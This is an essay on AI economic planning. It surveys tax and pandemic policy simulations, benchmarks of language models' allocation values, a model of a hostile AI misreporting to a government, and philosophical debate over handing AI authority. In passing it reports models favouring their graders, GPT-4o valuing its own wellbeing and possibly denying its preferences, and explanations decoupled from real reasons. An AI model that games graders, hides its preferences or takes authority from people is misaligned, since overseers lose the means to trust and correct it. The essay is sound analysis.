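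The benchmark that Fernández Salguero describes includes a misreporting test in which firms that exaggerated ended up worse off. He points out that the penalties deterred only the kind of exaggeration the test simulated, and that the test does not show whether they would deter groups who lie together. Better monitoring would help in some cases. An AI manager could check a mine's output against its electricity use and the weight of its lorries, but no instrument measures how much a miner would miss his crew. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, lists getting truthful reports as one of the serious problems of comprehensive AI planning, and would limit AI planning to firms, platforms and governments that operate within a competitive market.

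### Salesforce's AI Economist

Researchers at the software company Salesforce tried to build a planner that accounts for how people respond to its policies. Zheng, Trott and colleagues introduced the system in *The AI Economist* (2020) and described it more fully in a 2021 paper with the same main title.

The later paper's economy consists of four or ten simulated workers on a small grid, who gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. Some are more skilled builders than others. At the start of each of ten tax years, an AI planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The planner can't see anyone's skill.

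Learning happens on two levels. In the inner level, each worker learns by trial and error to get the most money for the least effort under the current taxes. In the outer level, the planner changes the taxes and receives a reward when social welfare rises. Learning on both levels at once is unstable, because a change in taxes also changes what is best for the workers, and the planner may judge a tax by workers who haven't yet adjusted to it. The researchers therefore trained the workers before the planner began to optimise. They gradually introduced a penalty for effort and then taxes, and exposed the workers to many random tax rates.

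As its measure of welfare, the AI planner used either equality multiplied by productivity or the sum of the workers' utilities, with less weight on those with higher incomes. The benchmark was a well-known formula for optimal taxes by the economist Emmanuel Saez. With four workers, the planner beat the formula by 12% on equality times productivity and by 8% on weighted utility. With ten workers, the gains were 8.6% and 2%. The 2020 version reported a 16% gain on equality times productivity.

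The simulation did reveal things that a formula would miss. Workers learned to avoid tax by earning a lot in one year and little in the next. An economist using standard methods on the simulated data would also have badly underestimated how strongly incomes respond to taxes. The estimate would have been 0.87, but Saez's formula worked best with a value of about 3. Much of the gap arose because workers affected one another through trade.

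In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that patterns in past data may break down when policy changes, because people change their behaviour in response. Zheng and colleagues write that their method avoids this problem because the simulated workers adapt to each new policy. The claim is true within the simulation, but it holds for a real economy only if real people adapt in the same way.

In the 2020 paper, Zheng and colleagues tested this with groups of four Americans, recruited online and paid partly by results. The researchers had to remove trading because they found no usable way for people to do it. They also had to shrink the income brackets by a factor of three because people earned less than the AI workers. With these changes, the AI's tax schedule roughly matched Saez's on equality and productivity and beat it on weighted welfare. But people blocked each other from the wood and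 stone or trapped rivals in corners, which the AI workers had never learned to do. The researchers did not endorse the schedule for a real economy.

Later researchers have replaced the simulated workers with language models. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, used up to 100 such workers, with incomes drawn from US census data and invented biographies, such as that of an entrepreneur who resents high taxes. Their planner, also a language model, reached about 90% of the best welfare score available. *TaxAgent* (2025) describes another language-model planner that improved equality without much loss of productivity. Both studies are simulations of tax policy, which governments can reverse more easily than the closure of a mine.

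### A pandemic policy that 33 of 51 states would prefer

*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) presents the version of the AI Economist closest to real policy, applying it to the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States. The adapting agents were the governments of the 50 states and Washington, D.C. Each chose how strict to make its restrictions, from 0 to 100%. A federal planner set daily payments to residents of $0 to $55 per person, which made strict rules easier for states to afford.

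The researchers fitted the simulation to records of deaths, unemployment and actual restrictions up to November 2020, and used December to tune it. Stricter rules lowered infections after a delay of 29 days and raised unemployment. Each government's welfare was a weighted average of a health score, based on deaths, and an economic score, based on output:

F = αH + (1 − α)E

The weight α represents how much a government cares about health. Trott and colleagues inferred it from each government's actual policy by choosing the weight that made that policy look best.

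Federal welfare was 4.7% higher under the AI policies than under the real ones. The AI imposed stricter rules early and relaxed them sooner, which led to far fewer deaths but higher average unemployment. Only 33 of the 51 state-level actors gained, largely because the AI policies paid out an average of $35 billion, compared with $630 billion under the real policies. States had benefited from those payments, while the federal score also counted the cost of borrowing to fund them. As with the mine, part of the national gain came from ending a subsidy that particular places had relied on. When the researchers gave health much more weight in the federal planner's objective, the planner paid out $4.4 trillion and the states did considerably better.

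The count of 33 also doesn't show who lost within each state, because the simulation treated everyone in a state alike. It made no distinction between a waiter whose restaurant closed and an accountant who worked from home.

The simulated 4.7% may not hold in the real world. The model explained 80% of the variation in unemployment and 39% of the variation in deaths in the 2020 data. For the early 2021 data, which were not used to fit the model, the figures fell to 54% and 35%. That test covered only policies that states had followed, and since no state followed the policies behind the 4.7%, there are no data to check it against.

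Lucas's warning applies here too. State governments adapted to federal payments, but the public did not adapt, because a fixed equation represented its behaviour. A given level of restrictions always produced the same infection rate, whether it was the first lockdown or the third. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that tired people may stop complying, and that they trained the policies on data nobody had in March 2020.

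They did test what would happen if the estimated effects of restrictions were too large or too small, and the AI's advantage survived most such errors. This is reassuring about the size of the effects but not about the form of the equations, because changing the numbers in a model that omits lockdown fatigue doesn't add it.

### Why a closure is harder to check than a proof

An AI manager's decision to close the mine is harder to check than a mathematical proof, which a computer can verify line by line, or a program, which a programmer can run on test cases. The full effects of closing the mine take years to appear, and nobody ever sees what would have happened had it stayed open. Even the visible effects can mislead, as when American factory towns recovered from Chinese competition but their former factory workers, on average, did not.

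The 2026 planning benchmark shows that an AI planner can do well on the parts of the job that can be checked while the rest remains untested. Its arithmetic is accurate almost to the limit of the computer's precision, the planner won in all 15 of the main test economies, and every final audit came back positive. Fernández Salguero distinguishes verification, which asks whether the code solves its equations correctly, from validation, which asks whether those equations describe a real economy well enough for the purpose. The benchmark did well at verification but had no external validation, and several of its audits assumed the result they were supposed to test.

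Whether an AI's work can be checked also affects how it learns. Training can reward a model for a proof that a computer has confirmed. For a closure plan, the reward would have to come from a simulation or from the opinion of a grader who doesn't know the long-run result either. An AI manager trained on such opinions might only get better at writing plans that graders like, much as the later snapshots of o3 sided more with their grader.

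Governments could make the effects of some closures easier to check. If ten similar mines were losing money, the manager could close five at random and compare the workers at the closed mines with those at the open ones. The comparison would be imperfect, because the open mines would gain the closed mines' customers and do better than they otherwise would have. Ten mines is also a small sample, and a country with only one shipyard can't run this kind of test on shipyards.

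Even a good experiment would be slow. Hyman's study had to follow workers' earnings for ten years to show how much retraining was worth. An AI manager that closed sectors every year would complete ten rounds of closures before it learned how the first turned out.

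## Which values current AI models apply when they allocate

Because an AI manager would learn slowly from its own closures, a lot depends on the values it starts with. Its builders could give it a social welfare function, but a language model would also have leanings from its training and might favour some people over others without being asked to. Researchers have begun to measure these leanings by putting models in charge of other people's work, money and medical care.

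### Twenty models hand out work

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave a language model sole control over assigning work to twelve recipients, which are smaller language models of very unequal ability. In each round the allocator gives one recipient a maths problem or a question that requires combining several facts, and if that recipient fails, it gives the task to another. The allocator starts with a public rating of each recipient's general ability, and later sees the results of the three most recent rounds. A run lasts about 100 rounds, and there are 63 sets of tasks. The researchers grouped the tasks so that the same recipients stay strong throughout a run, which forces the allocator to choose between output and equality.

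Each task counts as a job, so a recipient with more tasks has more welfare. The researchers measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and close to 1 when one recipient gets everything. Efficiency is return on investment (ROI), the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing them. The overall score is

Score = (1 − Gini) × ROI

They tested 20 models from 2025 and four simple rules. The table shows the rules and a selection of the models, with fairness meaning 1 − Gini. (The scores are not exactly the product of the other two columns, presumably because they average over many runs.)

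| Allocator | Rank among models | Score | Fairness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had least work | – | 36.46 | 0.959 | 38.90 |
| Rule: one of the few best performers | – | 31.24 | 0.250 | 122.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 1 | 30.13 | 0.594 | 53.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 29.04 | 0.531 | 59.38 |
| Kimi-K2 | 3 | 28.48 | 0.637 | 47.61 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 4 | 28.06 | 0.446 | 69.46 |
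| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 27.98 | 0.490 | 68.93 |
| Rule: random | – | 27.63 | 0.817 | 33.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 13 | 24.20 | 0.525 | 48.20 |
| Grok 4 | 16 | 22.20 | 0.619 | 34.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 18.66 | 0.444 | 46.79 |
| GPT-5-High | 20 | 17.97 | 0.415 | 44.26 |
| Rule: one of the six best performers | – | 17.01 | 0.534 | 34.25 |

GPT-5-High scored 0.415 for fairness, about the score it would get if five of the twelve recipients shared all the work equally and the other seven got none. Shi and colleagues treat any score below 0.6 as high inequality, and 18 of the 20 models scored below 0.6.

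General ability was a poor guide to these results. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 shared first place on Arena, which ranks chatbots by whose answers people prefer, but ranked 19th and 13th as allocators. DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best allocator, was 25th on Arena. This is partly because the top Arena models relied more on the recipients' initial ratings, even when the results favoured other recipients. An AI manager that did the same might keep sending orders to a famous shipyard while a better one had no work.

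The allocations also changed with the prompt. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. They then used prompts to push the five best and five worst models to share the work more equally. Promising a reward for equality or threatening a penalty for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by six or seven points. Appeals to evidence and to the value of fairness raised fairness by only 0.03 and 0.02, respectively. The threat had the largest effect on Claude Sonnet 4, raising its fairness by 0.23 and lowering its efficiency by about a quarter. Anyone who could write part of an AI manager's prompt might therefore be able to change who gets work.

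No one seems to have published a rerun on 2026 models, so these figures describe systems that are more than a year old.

### Whether the models are utilitarian

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models lean strongly towards utilitarianism, because they put output ahead of equality. The models' allocations were clearly unequal, but produced surprisingly little output in return. A rule that chose among the few best performers was about 1.8 times as efficient as Hunyuan-TurboS, the most efficient model. Grok 4 was much less fair than random assignment and hardly more efficient, so recipients lost work for almost no gain in output. The simplest fairness rule was both fairer and more efficient than Grok 4.

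High output is also different from high welfare. If each task is worth one unit of welfare, a hundred tasks are worth a hundred units however the allocator divides them. A utilitarian who cared only about the twelve recipients would then have no reason to favour the strong ones, and she would spread the tasks out if a tenth task meant less to someone than a first. She would concentrate tasks on the strong recipients only if the answers were valuable to people outside the group, and the benchmark includes no such people.

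Models behave differently when the scarce resource is a kidney. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models which of two patients should get a transplant when one of them had drunk heavily, smoked, used drugs or eaten badly. The models rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on a five-point scale, almost the same as people's rating of 4.42. But most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models mostly chose to decide at random. Longer reasoning, if anything, made the models favour a lottery more. A utilitarian would have asked which patient would benefit more from the kidney.

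Giving a model a persona can also change which allocations it rates as fair. In one set of problems in *Fair Like Us?* (2026), Phi-4-14B rated every proportional allocation as fair, but only 3% of them when the prompt gave it a "selfish" persona. "Utilitarian" is therefore a poor label for the models in general, since the allocations they favour depend on the resource and the wording.

### Shareholders, employees, consumers and society

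Closing a mine sets its employees against consumers and taxpayers. Foster and Rawski, in *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, measured how one model weighs groups like these. Their AI runs a single imaginary firm and is a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. In each of 1,000 scenarios it chose among two to five options for wages, for price and output, or for spending on a wider social benefit. Each option came with figures for the welfare of shareholders, employees, consumers and society. Foster and Rawski then worked backwards from the choices to the weights θ in

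U = (θ₁W₁^ρ + θ₂W₂^ρ + θ₃W₃^ρ + θ₄W₄^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Each W is one group's welfare, and the weights add up to 1. The number ρ sets how easily a gain to one group makes up for a loss to another, and at ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum.

Without any guidance, the model gave employees almost three times the weight of consumers. If the weights are used as simple multipliers, the miners' loss of 30,000 points becomes nearly 90,000, which exceeds the others' gain of 40,000. The model's default weighting would therefore keep the mine open.

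Foster and Rawski tried two ways of changing the weight the model gives each group. They wrote prompts that stated the firm's industry and described its mission as that of a profit-maximiser, a non-profit or a firm that serves all four groups equally. They also fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 10,000 scenarios in which a set formula determined the right answer.

| | Shareholders | Employees | Consumers | Society |
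|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| **Profit-maximiser**, target | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Prompt | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Equal weights**, target | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Prompt | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| **Non-profit**, target | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
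| Prompt | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

Fine-tuning came closer to the target weights overall than prompting did for all three firms. The comparison slightly favours fine-tuning, because the prompts described a mission without stating the target numbers. Fine-tuning also missed several targets by more than chance would explain. A model trained to give weight only to profit still gave employees a weight of 0.27, and the model trained for a non-profit gave them much less weight than its target.

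The choice between prompting and fine-tuning could decide whether the mine closes. A designer who wanted equal weights would want it closed, because the unweighted sum favours closure. The fine-tuned model would also close it, but the prompted model would keep it open because it gives employees nearly four times as much weight as consumers.

Foster and Rawski used one small model and gave it exact figures for everyone's welfare. They acknowledge that real consequences are uncertain and contested, and that an organisation may be unable to state its values as a set of weights.

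### How many lives one life is worth

Another way to find a model's weights is to ask it repeatedly which of two outcomes it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models could answer only A or B, and the researchers asked each question in both orders. They then estimated each outcome's utility, a number for how much a model prefers it, and checked whether these numbers predicted choices left out of the estimate.

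In the conference version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues report an accuracy of 92.0% for GPT-4o, against 50.3% for a program that answers at random. Larger models contradicted themselves less. In the largest, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three options formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

To compare people, the researchers varied the number who benefit, N, and fitted a curve for each group:

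U(N) = a ln N + b

Mazeika and colleagues set two groups' utility curves equal to find how many lives in one group a model values as much as one life in the other. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

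Because the formula for GPT-4o's utility is logarithmic, saving 20 people instead of 10 adds as much utility as saving 20,000 instead of 10,000. Simply adding people up would make the second difference a thousand times larger.

The ratio of ten also depends heavily on the wording. The original question asks which state of the world the model prefers, without stating that the people in the other option will die. When a rerun stated this, GPT-4o's ratio fell from about 6 American lives for each Japanese life to 1.7, though the order of the countries stayed the same. An AI manager's decisions would depend on the size of the ratio, but even a weight of 1.7 on the miners would keep the mine open, since the threshold is 4/3.

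### One set of values or several

Mazeika and colleagues treat the remaining contradictions as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested that assumption on seven openly available models. In one of their four tasks, which used dilemmas about a runaway car, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. In nearly every combination of model and task, random noise around one ranking could not explain the pattern of such contradictions, even after the researchers controlled for wording, order and labels.

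A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. On the car dilemmas, gpt-oss-20b behaved as if it had about four rankings and drew one of them for each answer, while Gemma 4 31B behaved as if it had only one. An AI manager that behaved like gpt-oss-20b might close the mine on Monday and keep it open on Tuesday, given the same facts and prompt. Averaging many answers would hide this inconsistency, even though the miners' outcome would depend on a single answer.

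*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem when models put numbers on a person's preferences. If a model judges that someone would pay £30 for one item and £20 for another, it should also judge that £10 would compensate them for getting the second item instead of the first. The models' answers were too inconsistent for any single utility function to summarise them. An AI manager would need such numbers to compare a miner's loss with a commuter's gain.

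### From test questions to real sectors

Even a stable preference may not affect what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed that seven newer models have preferences consistent enough to predict with 94% accuracy on average. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better piece 76.8% of the time.

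This is good evidence that the models were not working towards the outcomes they said they preferred. It is less reassuring about an AI manager, whose job would be to choose between outcomes. Slama and colleagues, cited by Zhou and Ackerman, found that models' advice about donations followed their preferences, although their performance on tasks mostly did not. Choosing which sector gets a subsidy is more like giving advice on a donation than writing an essay.

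Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) ran the test closest to real sectors in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 to divide the national social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas, six times for each country. On average the models gave pensions 15.3% in Spain and 14.1% in Germany, compared with a real share of 40% to 45%. Housing got about four times its real share and employment about twice. In Spain, where the budget is $390 billion, the models' division would cut pensions by at least $96 billion a year.

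Some of that gap comes from the task. The models had to fund education, justice and the environment from the same money, and the reference figures for real spending leave little room for those. The prompt for Spain also mentioned a housing crisis and high youth unemployment. But it mentioned ageing too, and a finance minister would know that pensions are promises to people who have already retired and can't easily go back to work. The models didn't have to face those people or explain to them where the money had gone.

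Whether a model's leaning is a mistake often depends on the welfare formula. A utilitarian would object to Llama's extra weight on employees, while a prioritarian might welcome it if the employees were badly off. Other faults are mistakes on any moral view, such as closing a mine because the options came in a different order, or making some recipients worse off without helping anyone else.

### What to tell an AI whose aims are unknown

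A government that can't be sure of an AI's values still has to decide how much to rely on it. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models this problem with medical treatment. A designer chooses which facts about patients to give an AI, without knowing whether its goal is to help or harm, and then acts on its report.

Suppose a government knows that closing 40 of its country's 100 mines would do good and closing the other 60 would do harm, but doesn't know which mines are which. Each good closure adds 1 point and each harmful one subtracts 1. Without more information, the government should close none and score 0, because closing any given mine is more likely to do harm than good.

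Now the government tells the AI which 40 mines flood. In the best case, those are exactly the mines that should close, an aligned AI reports this, and the government scores 40. In the worst case, the same 40 should close, but a hostile AI reports that none of them should and that 40 of the 60 dry mines should. This report matches everything the government knows. Each dry mine now seems more likely than not to be a good closure, so the government closes all 60 and scores −60.

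The government could give the AI a less revealing fact that singles out only 19 mines. A hostile AI could then get at most those 19 closed. To get the other 81 closed, it would have to claim that at least half of them should close, which is more than the 40 the government knows about.

| What the AI learns | Best case | Worst case | Best option if the chance of a hostile AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
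| A fact that splits the mines 40/60 | +40 | −60 | below about 1/3 |
| A fact that singles out 19 mines | +19 | −19 | between about 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

More information helps if the AI is probably aligned and does harm if it is probably hostile. Checking the report against known totals limits the damage but can't prevent it. If fewer than a third or more than two thirds of the mines should close, the government should share everything when the AI is more likely to be aligned and nothing when it is more likely to be hostile.

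The hostile AI in *Friend or Foe* knows the whole truth and uses it to do as much harm as possible. None of the language models in these experiments behaved like that. They mostly had roughly acceptable values but weighted them oddly, and *Friend or Foe* leaves such partial alignment, along with repeated decisions, to later work. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that delegating every kind of decision to an AI requires nearly perfect alignment. Delegating particular kinds can be sensible even with moderate misalignment, provided the AI is sufficiently more knowledgeable or capable than the people it replaces. A model that gives employees too much weight might therefore be suitable for scheduling repairs at a mine but not for deciding whether the mine should exist.

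### Evidence that would justify trust

A government could begin with tests that don't require agreement about morality. It could ask a model to decide on the same closure hundreds of times, changing the names, the order of the options and the wording, and reject the model if its decision changed.

It could then estimate the model's weights from its choices in new cases, as Foster and Rawski did, and compare them with the weights the government had set. The acceptable error depends on the decision. If miners and commuters should count equally, a model that gives miners 1.2 times the weight of commuters still makes the right choice in the mine example, but a model that gives them 1.4 times the weight makes the wrong one.

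Questioning a model would not be enough, because it might behave differently with real money. The government could let it distribute a small budget, such as retraining grants in one county, and track what happens to both the people it pays and the people it refuses. In some of these trials, the grader should reward something that conflicts with what the government wants, as in the tests on o3.

A short run of good decisions would prove little. A manager that got a quarter of its closures wrong would still get ten in a row right about once in 18 attempts. To be 95% confident that it went wrong less than 1% of the time, the government would need about 300 independent decisions without a bad one. No country has 300 comparable mines to close, so most of the evidence would have to come from smaller decisions that officials can reverse, and from past closures with known results, as long as the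 model did not learn those results in training.

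## Whether deciding better gives an AI the right to decide

Suppose an AI manager has passed every test its government could devise, and closing the mine really is the best choice. The miners could accept both facts and still ask who gave the AI manager the right to make that choice for them.

Whether people accept a decision is separate from whether it is correct and whether its maker had the right to make it. A football referee's decision stands even when a fan can see that it is wrong, and the crowd may boo a correct decision or cheer a mistaken one.

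Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind other people. Many social scientists, following Max Weber, instead use the word for acceptance, people's belief that their rulers have that right. But skilful propaganda can make a government popular without giving it any right to rule, and people can hate a lawful tax. Acceptance would be especially poor evidence of legitimacy if the AI manager had used schools and local media to lower people's expectations.

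### The state as a service provider

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published the essay "Against Against Handover" in October 2026. Handover means deliberately giving AI lasting authority over a society's direction. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Alexander distinguishes handover from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers even at the expense of human interests. Supporters of handover put human interests first and think aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests best.

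Alexander's argument has three steps:

1. The state is a service provider.
2. People may automate a service when machines do it better.
3. So if machines govern better, people may automate government.

Some of this is hard to deny. States collect rubbish and pay pensions, and nobody has a right to do these jobs badly. If software can pay a retired miner's pension in a day and a clerk takes six weeks, the miner has no reason to insist on the clerk. Human officials also have no special claim to their posts, since a minister doesn't own the power to close mines.

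A haircut is good if the customer likes it. But when a million people want a mine closed and 10,000 don't, nobody can say whether closing it is better without first deciding how much each group's welfare counts. States settle such disagreements as well as carrying out what is decided. And unlike a customer who can change barbers, a miner who is unhappy with his state has to leave his country to get a different one.

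The second premise has exceptions. If an AI could predict exactly how every citizen would vote, a country could save the cost of elections and still get the same winners. Most people would think something had been lost, because the voters would not have made the choice themselves. They might get used to it, as they got used to cash machines, but their acceptance would not show that a forecast can rightfully replace a vote.

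Even if a state is entitled to automate any one of its services, it might not be entitled to automate all of them. A hospital can hire outside firms to do its laundry, catering and payroll. If it also hired one of those firms to choose the contractors and judge their work, nobody would be left to represent the hospital.

Alexander describes five forms that handover could take, which Parekh lists as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer who opposes handover, reads him as favouring the last. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes him as describing how people would build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned and ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". Unlike a diner who lets the chef choose her meal, the people making this request would be deciding for everyone else and could not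 leave afterwards.

### Authority that helps people act on their own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a more careful argument for basing authority on competence. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that someone normally has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by relying on your own judgement. He called this the service conception of authority. For example, a walker who wants to reach a village before dark does better to obey her mountain guide than to argue at every fork.

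Raz's view fits much of what an AI manager might do. Mine operators already have reason to keep the electricity grid stable and to avoid flooding their neighbours' tunnels. If they do both more reliably by following the AI manager's pumping schedule than by making their own, the AI manager has authority over pumping, on Raz's view.

This sort of authority can cover some people and not others, though. In Raz's example, an expert in pharmacology may have no duty to defer to the government on drug safety because she knows more than its officials do. An AI manager might similarly have authority over a commuter but not over a geologist who knows the mine's seams better than the system does. This creates a difficulty for closing the mine, because a closure has to apply to everybody or nobody.

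A bigger difficulty is that Raz's test counts only the miner's own reasons. His wage and his friends at work are reasons to keep the mine open. He may also have a moral reason to give up his job for a million other people, but that depends on how much their small gains count against his large loss. Under the formula that gives extra weight to the badly off, the mine closes at e = 1 and stays open at e = 2. Nobody can apply Raz's test to the closure without first settling how to weigh the gains against the loss, so the test can't show that the AI manager has the right to settle it.

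Raz later said explicitly that the test applies only where deciding well matters more than deciding for oneself. Most people would refuse to let an expert choose their spouse, however good the expert's record. One of the main disagreements over handover is whether deciding the future of an economy is more like choosing a spouse or setting a pumping schedule.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall rejected Raz's test altogether. You might retire richer if you did everything a brilliant investor told you, but she would have no right to command you, and you wouldn't wrong anyone by ignoring her.

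### Expertise and the right to rule

David Estlund built a theory of democracy around the gap that Darwall points to. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he examines epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. He accepts that some political answers are better than others and that some people are more likely to find them, but denies that this gives those people the right to rule. He imagines someone asking the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

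Estlund thinks that power over people needs a justification that every reasonable (he says "qualified") point of view could accept. A utilitarian and a prioritarian can both be reasonable, and the utilitarian has no reason to accept an AI manager with e = 2 as her ruler just because prioritarians find it wise. People could also reasonably reject rule by the educated, even if the educated vote better on the whole, because the educated may share a bias that nobody has identified. Language models give this worry some substance, since researchers had to compare hundreds of outcomes before they could estimate how GPT-4o ranks lives in different countries.

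Critics object that Estlund gets everyone's acceptance only by deciding whose acceptance counts. Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), argues that people also have a right to competent government. A defendant can complain if the jury ignored the evidence, and miners can complain if the minister who closed their mine couldn't understand a forecast. That is a good reason to take decisions away from bad decision-makers, but it doesn't show that an AI should get them, because a competent minister would also satisfy that right.

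One of Estlund's examples is more helpful to supporters of handover. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help with the injured. He never agreed to obey her, but it would be wrong of him to refuse, and Estlund concludes that she has authority over him. Someone who expects human governments to stumble into nuclear war could say that humanity is in the passenger's position. But the attendant's authority ends when the ambulances arrive, while handover is meant to last. A loss-making mine is also much less urgent than a plane crash, since a country can usually take a year to debate what to do about it.

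### Whether anyone can be an expert in welfare weights

Estlund concedes that some people know better than others. This is plainly true of coal prices but less obviously true of welfare weights. Facts about people's lives don't determine those weights, so an expert in them would need moral knowledge.

Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people can have moral expertise. Someone who knows the arguments, avoids confusion and has time to think should reach a sound moral conclusion more often than someone who doesn't. An AI manager might have all these advantages, and its advice could improve a minister's view without replacing it. For example, it could warn her that her preferred formula would let a gain too small to notice, for one very badly off person, outweigh the whole mine. Or it could point out that she had counted the miners' poverty twice, once in their welfare scores and again in their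 weights.

An expert who went further and named the right value of e would be harder to recognise. People trust a weather forecaster because they can check the forecast against the next day's weather. The philosopher Sarah McGrath has argued that moral judgement allows no comparable check, because people can grade a supposed moral expert only by using other moral judgements. If an AI manager settled on e = 1.3, which keeps the mine open, prioritarians might call it wise and utilitarians might call it faulty, and no later event would show who was right.

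There may also be no correct welfare weights for the expert to know in advance. If the weights partly express what the members of a society are willing to ask of one another, then their decision helps to make a weight the right one, and an expert who named it beforehand would be guessing at a choice nobody had made. Moral realists would disagree, since they think there is a correct answer whatever people decide. But as Alison Hills has argued about moral testimony in general, a person can learn from someone else that an act is right without understanding why. A realist minister who simply adopted the AI manager's weights could tell the miners that their loss counted for less than they had hoped, but she could not explain why.

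### Decisions that nobody can explain

John Danaher extended Estlund's argument to machines in "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016). Algocracy is his name for rule by algorithm. He starts from the idea that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand the grounds for them. People can't understand some algorithms because the owners keep them secret. Other algorithms are too complicated for anyone to follow, even if a law forces companies to publish the code. Danaher concentrates on this second kind.

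Suppose the AI manager picks one mine out of ten because of a pattern across thousands of variables, including freight rates, school rolls and electricity prices. An official can announce the choice to the miners, but she can't discuss the reasons with them. Danaher thought that resisting such systems would probably fail, and that success would lead to many worse decisions, because algorithms often do decide better. He also doubted that human reviewers, AI tools that help citizens keep up, or other ways of keeping people involved would be enough. He ended rather gloomily, suggesting that societies may be building ways of deciding that leave people little room to participate.

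Language models have since changed the problem, because they can explain any decision fluently and at any length. But the explanation may have little to do with what produced the decision, and training that rewards convincing explanations could make this worse. Ministers also sometimes give a respectable reason instead of the real one. Journalists, courts and political rivals have had a long time to learn how to catch ministers doing this, but they have not yet had that long with language models.

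Seth Lazar argues in "Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation" (2024) that it isn't enough for power to serve good ends. The people who hold it must also be entitled to it and follow proper procedures, and citizens must be able to tell whether they meet both conditions. So the powerful owe an explanation to the whole political community, as well as to the people a decision harms.

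The public would need to know which alternatives the AI manager had compared, how much it expected each group to gain or lose, which weights it had used, and who had chosen those weights and under what law. A letter telling each miner how his mine had scored would not be enough, and neither would the model's code. A government could publish all the necessary information even if no human could follow the forecast itself. But the public would then have to trust the forecast, and a small error in it can reverse the decision.

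Defenders of AI decision-making reply that people trust many things they don't understand. Doctors prescribe lithium without fully knowing how it works, because trials have shown that it does. That seems a fair answer where there are enough trials, but no country has enough mines to test decisions about them that way. Patients can also refuse lithium, while people affected by an AI manager's decision may not be able to refuse it.

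### Consent and self-determination

Teslo's objection centres on the power to refuse. She asks where the consent of most of humanity comes into handover, and what democracy would mean in a civilisation whose direction people no longer decide. She also doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough. Alexander would have people determine this to their own satisfaction, but only a few engineers and officials could run the tests, and the miners may not be convinced by the same evidence.

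In a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about eight in ten US adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). In a survey of just over 2,000 US adults by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI (Teslo, *Building an unpopular world*, 2026).

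The nine-point gap between those two answers suggests that wording matters, and Teslo is not a neutral source, but the two surveys point the same way. They are about AI in general, though, and someone who wants humans in charge might still welcome an AI that chose which mines should lose their subsidies. The surveys also measure only acceptance. If 80% of Americans came to favour handover, it would be much easier to carry out, but it would still be unclear whether they could give away the say of the other 20%, or of people not yet born. A vote for an irreversible handover also faces the objection John Stuart Mill raised to people selling themselves into slavery, that the choice would end the very freedom that was supposed to justify it.

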